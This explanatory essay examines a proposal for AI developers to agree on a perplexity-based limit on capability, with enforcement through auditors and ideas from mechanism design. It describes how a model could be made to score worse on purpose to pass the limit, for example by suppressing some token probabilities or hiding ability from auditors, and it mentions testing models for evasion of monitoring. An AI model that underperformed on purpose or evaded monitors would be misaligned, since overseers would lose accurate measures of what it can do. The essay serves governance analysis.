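Both teams would do better if they kept a promise of full safety, since each would win half of the races and none would end in disaster. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.82 would win two thirds of them. It would win safely 54% of the time, its rival's chance of a safe victory would fall to 34%, and 12% of races would end in disaster. The teams therefore need someone to check that they keep the promise.

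The percentages depend on harsh assumptions, especially that the race happens once and the winner takes everything. Real developers release a series of models and can respond to one another between releases. Some have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

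### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed that all the leading developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued on November 22, 2026 for a shared measure of progress called perplexity. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on the limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that didn't comply.

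A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity, so a limit on capability is a value of either measure that developers agree not to go below.

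According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as replacing the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

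Loss has the advantages of being a single number and not depending on the tasks a tester chooses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### How to get a worse score on purpose

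A perplexity limit would give developers an incentive to make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of the incentive most metrics create.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 reduces the probability of one token in a hundred to a millionth of its proper value. Its loss rises by 0.01 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to 0.84. The model now complies with a rule that loss must stay above 0.75, although it predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before.

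Scores can also differ without any cheating. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage and have a total loss of 140 on it. If one divides the passage into 175 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.70. Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. One way would presumably be to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Manheim objected that competitors should not have to argue for a correction before the rule is fair to them.

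Other cases are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a developer trains a model to predict several tokens at once, or chooses training data that happen to worsen the model's perplexity score. Either could be an attempt to avoid the limit or an ordinary research decision. Manheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

### Effort that moves elsewhere

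Kaplan's other objections would apply even if nobody faked a score. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. This can make it far more capable while barely changing the loss. Faisal gives figures from Kaplan's post for four older OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

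| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise finds little difference between the pretraining scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

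A limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make AI less safe. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. The company says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would leave unaffected. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the companies would shift their efforts to methods it didn't restrict.

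These objections concern a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also measure finished models' abilities and how much AI speeds up AI research, and test whether the models can evade monitoring. These additions are extra features in Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms. They help if developers find it easier to respect the limit than to manipulate all the measures together.

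### What enforcement would need

An independent party would have to run the tests on text the developers had not seen. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train a model further to see whether its developer has hidden some of its ability. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies, since the most capable models may never be released. Enforcement would also require someone to settle disputed cases and a penalty that outweighed the advantage of getting ahead.

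Auditors might also help enforce limits without revealing as much about each developer's progress to its rivals. Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors where it stands, and that kind of knowledge raises risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An auditor could hold the scores privately, as Vickrey's trusted person would hold all the bids, and tell each developer only whether its rivals had kept to the limit.

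Enforcement may become harder the longer a limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues expect developers to keep finding better training methods that they may not use. If the limit ends or somebody breaks it, these unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability, so developers have more and more to gain from breaking it. Thieves could also pass the methods to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict this research as well, but they support a perplexity limit even without that restriction because it would gain time and set a standard that people could improve.

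Governments are the obvious enforcers. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have proposed an international organization that could slow development when necessary. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But governments also compete with each other, and OpenAI describes the most capable systems as a growing national interest. An American agency might be reluctant to enforce a limit if it thought Chinese companies were ignoring it.

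### Who guards the guardians

Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, discussed enforcement in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* A designer writes a game with certain legal moves, but people play a larger game in which they can also break the rules or bribe whoever enforces them. The rules succeed only if obeying them is an equilibrium of the larger game.

Suppose an AI company would gain $1 billion by passing a limit early, and an auditor earns $1 million a year for checking that it complies. The company could pay the auditor far more than that to stay silent. A second auditor could watch the first, but someone would have to watch the second too. Hurwicz argued that this chain can end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them, provided they have enough power to make others comply. In an AI company, these might include employees who report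 a breach even if they lose their jobs for it, so the mechanism would include legal protection for them.

Ostrom's research offers an answer that depends less on unusual honesty. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared land or water for centuries without an outside authority in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. On Spanish irrigation canals where farmers took water in turn, the next in line had a strong reason to make sure the current user stopped on time. Monitoring was little burden to the people who did it because they benefited directly.

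The communities that lasted generally had clear membership, rules that their members could change, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. AI developers have some of these advantages. Only a few companies lead the field, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their staff have the skills to check a rival's work. If these companies audited one another, they would not need a final auditor above them, although they might all agree to overlook the same breach.

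Ostrom also found that such groups needed governments to respect their right to make rules. This could matter for AI because competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Altman argues that the leading companies have already agreed with the White House to develop common safety standards, but that promise is much weaker than permission to enforce a limit.

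Breaches are harder to detect and correct in AI than on a pasture. Everyone in Törbel could see an extra cow on the mountain, whereas a company can train a model in secret. A farmer who took too much water gained a little and faced the same neighbours the next week. But if passing a limit gave one company a decisive lead, the others could no longer punish it, so penalties that started small and grew with each offence would come too late. Self-policing therefore has a better chance if developers set the first limit well below the level that would give a decisive lead, so that they have time to respond to a breach.
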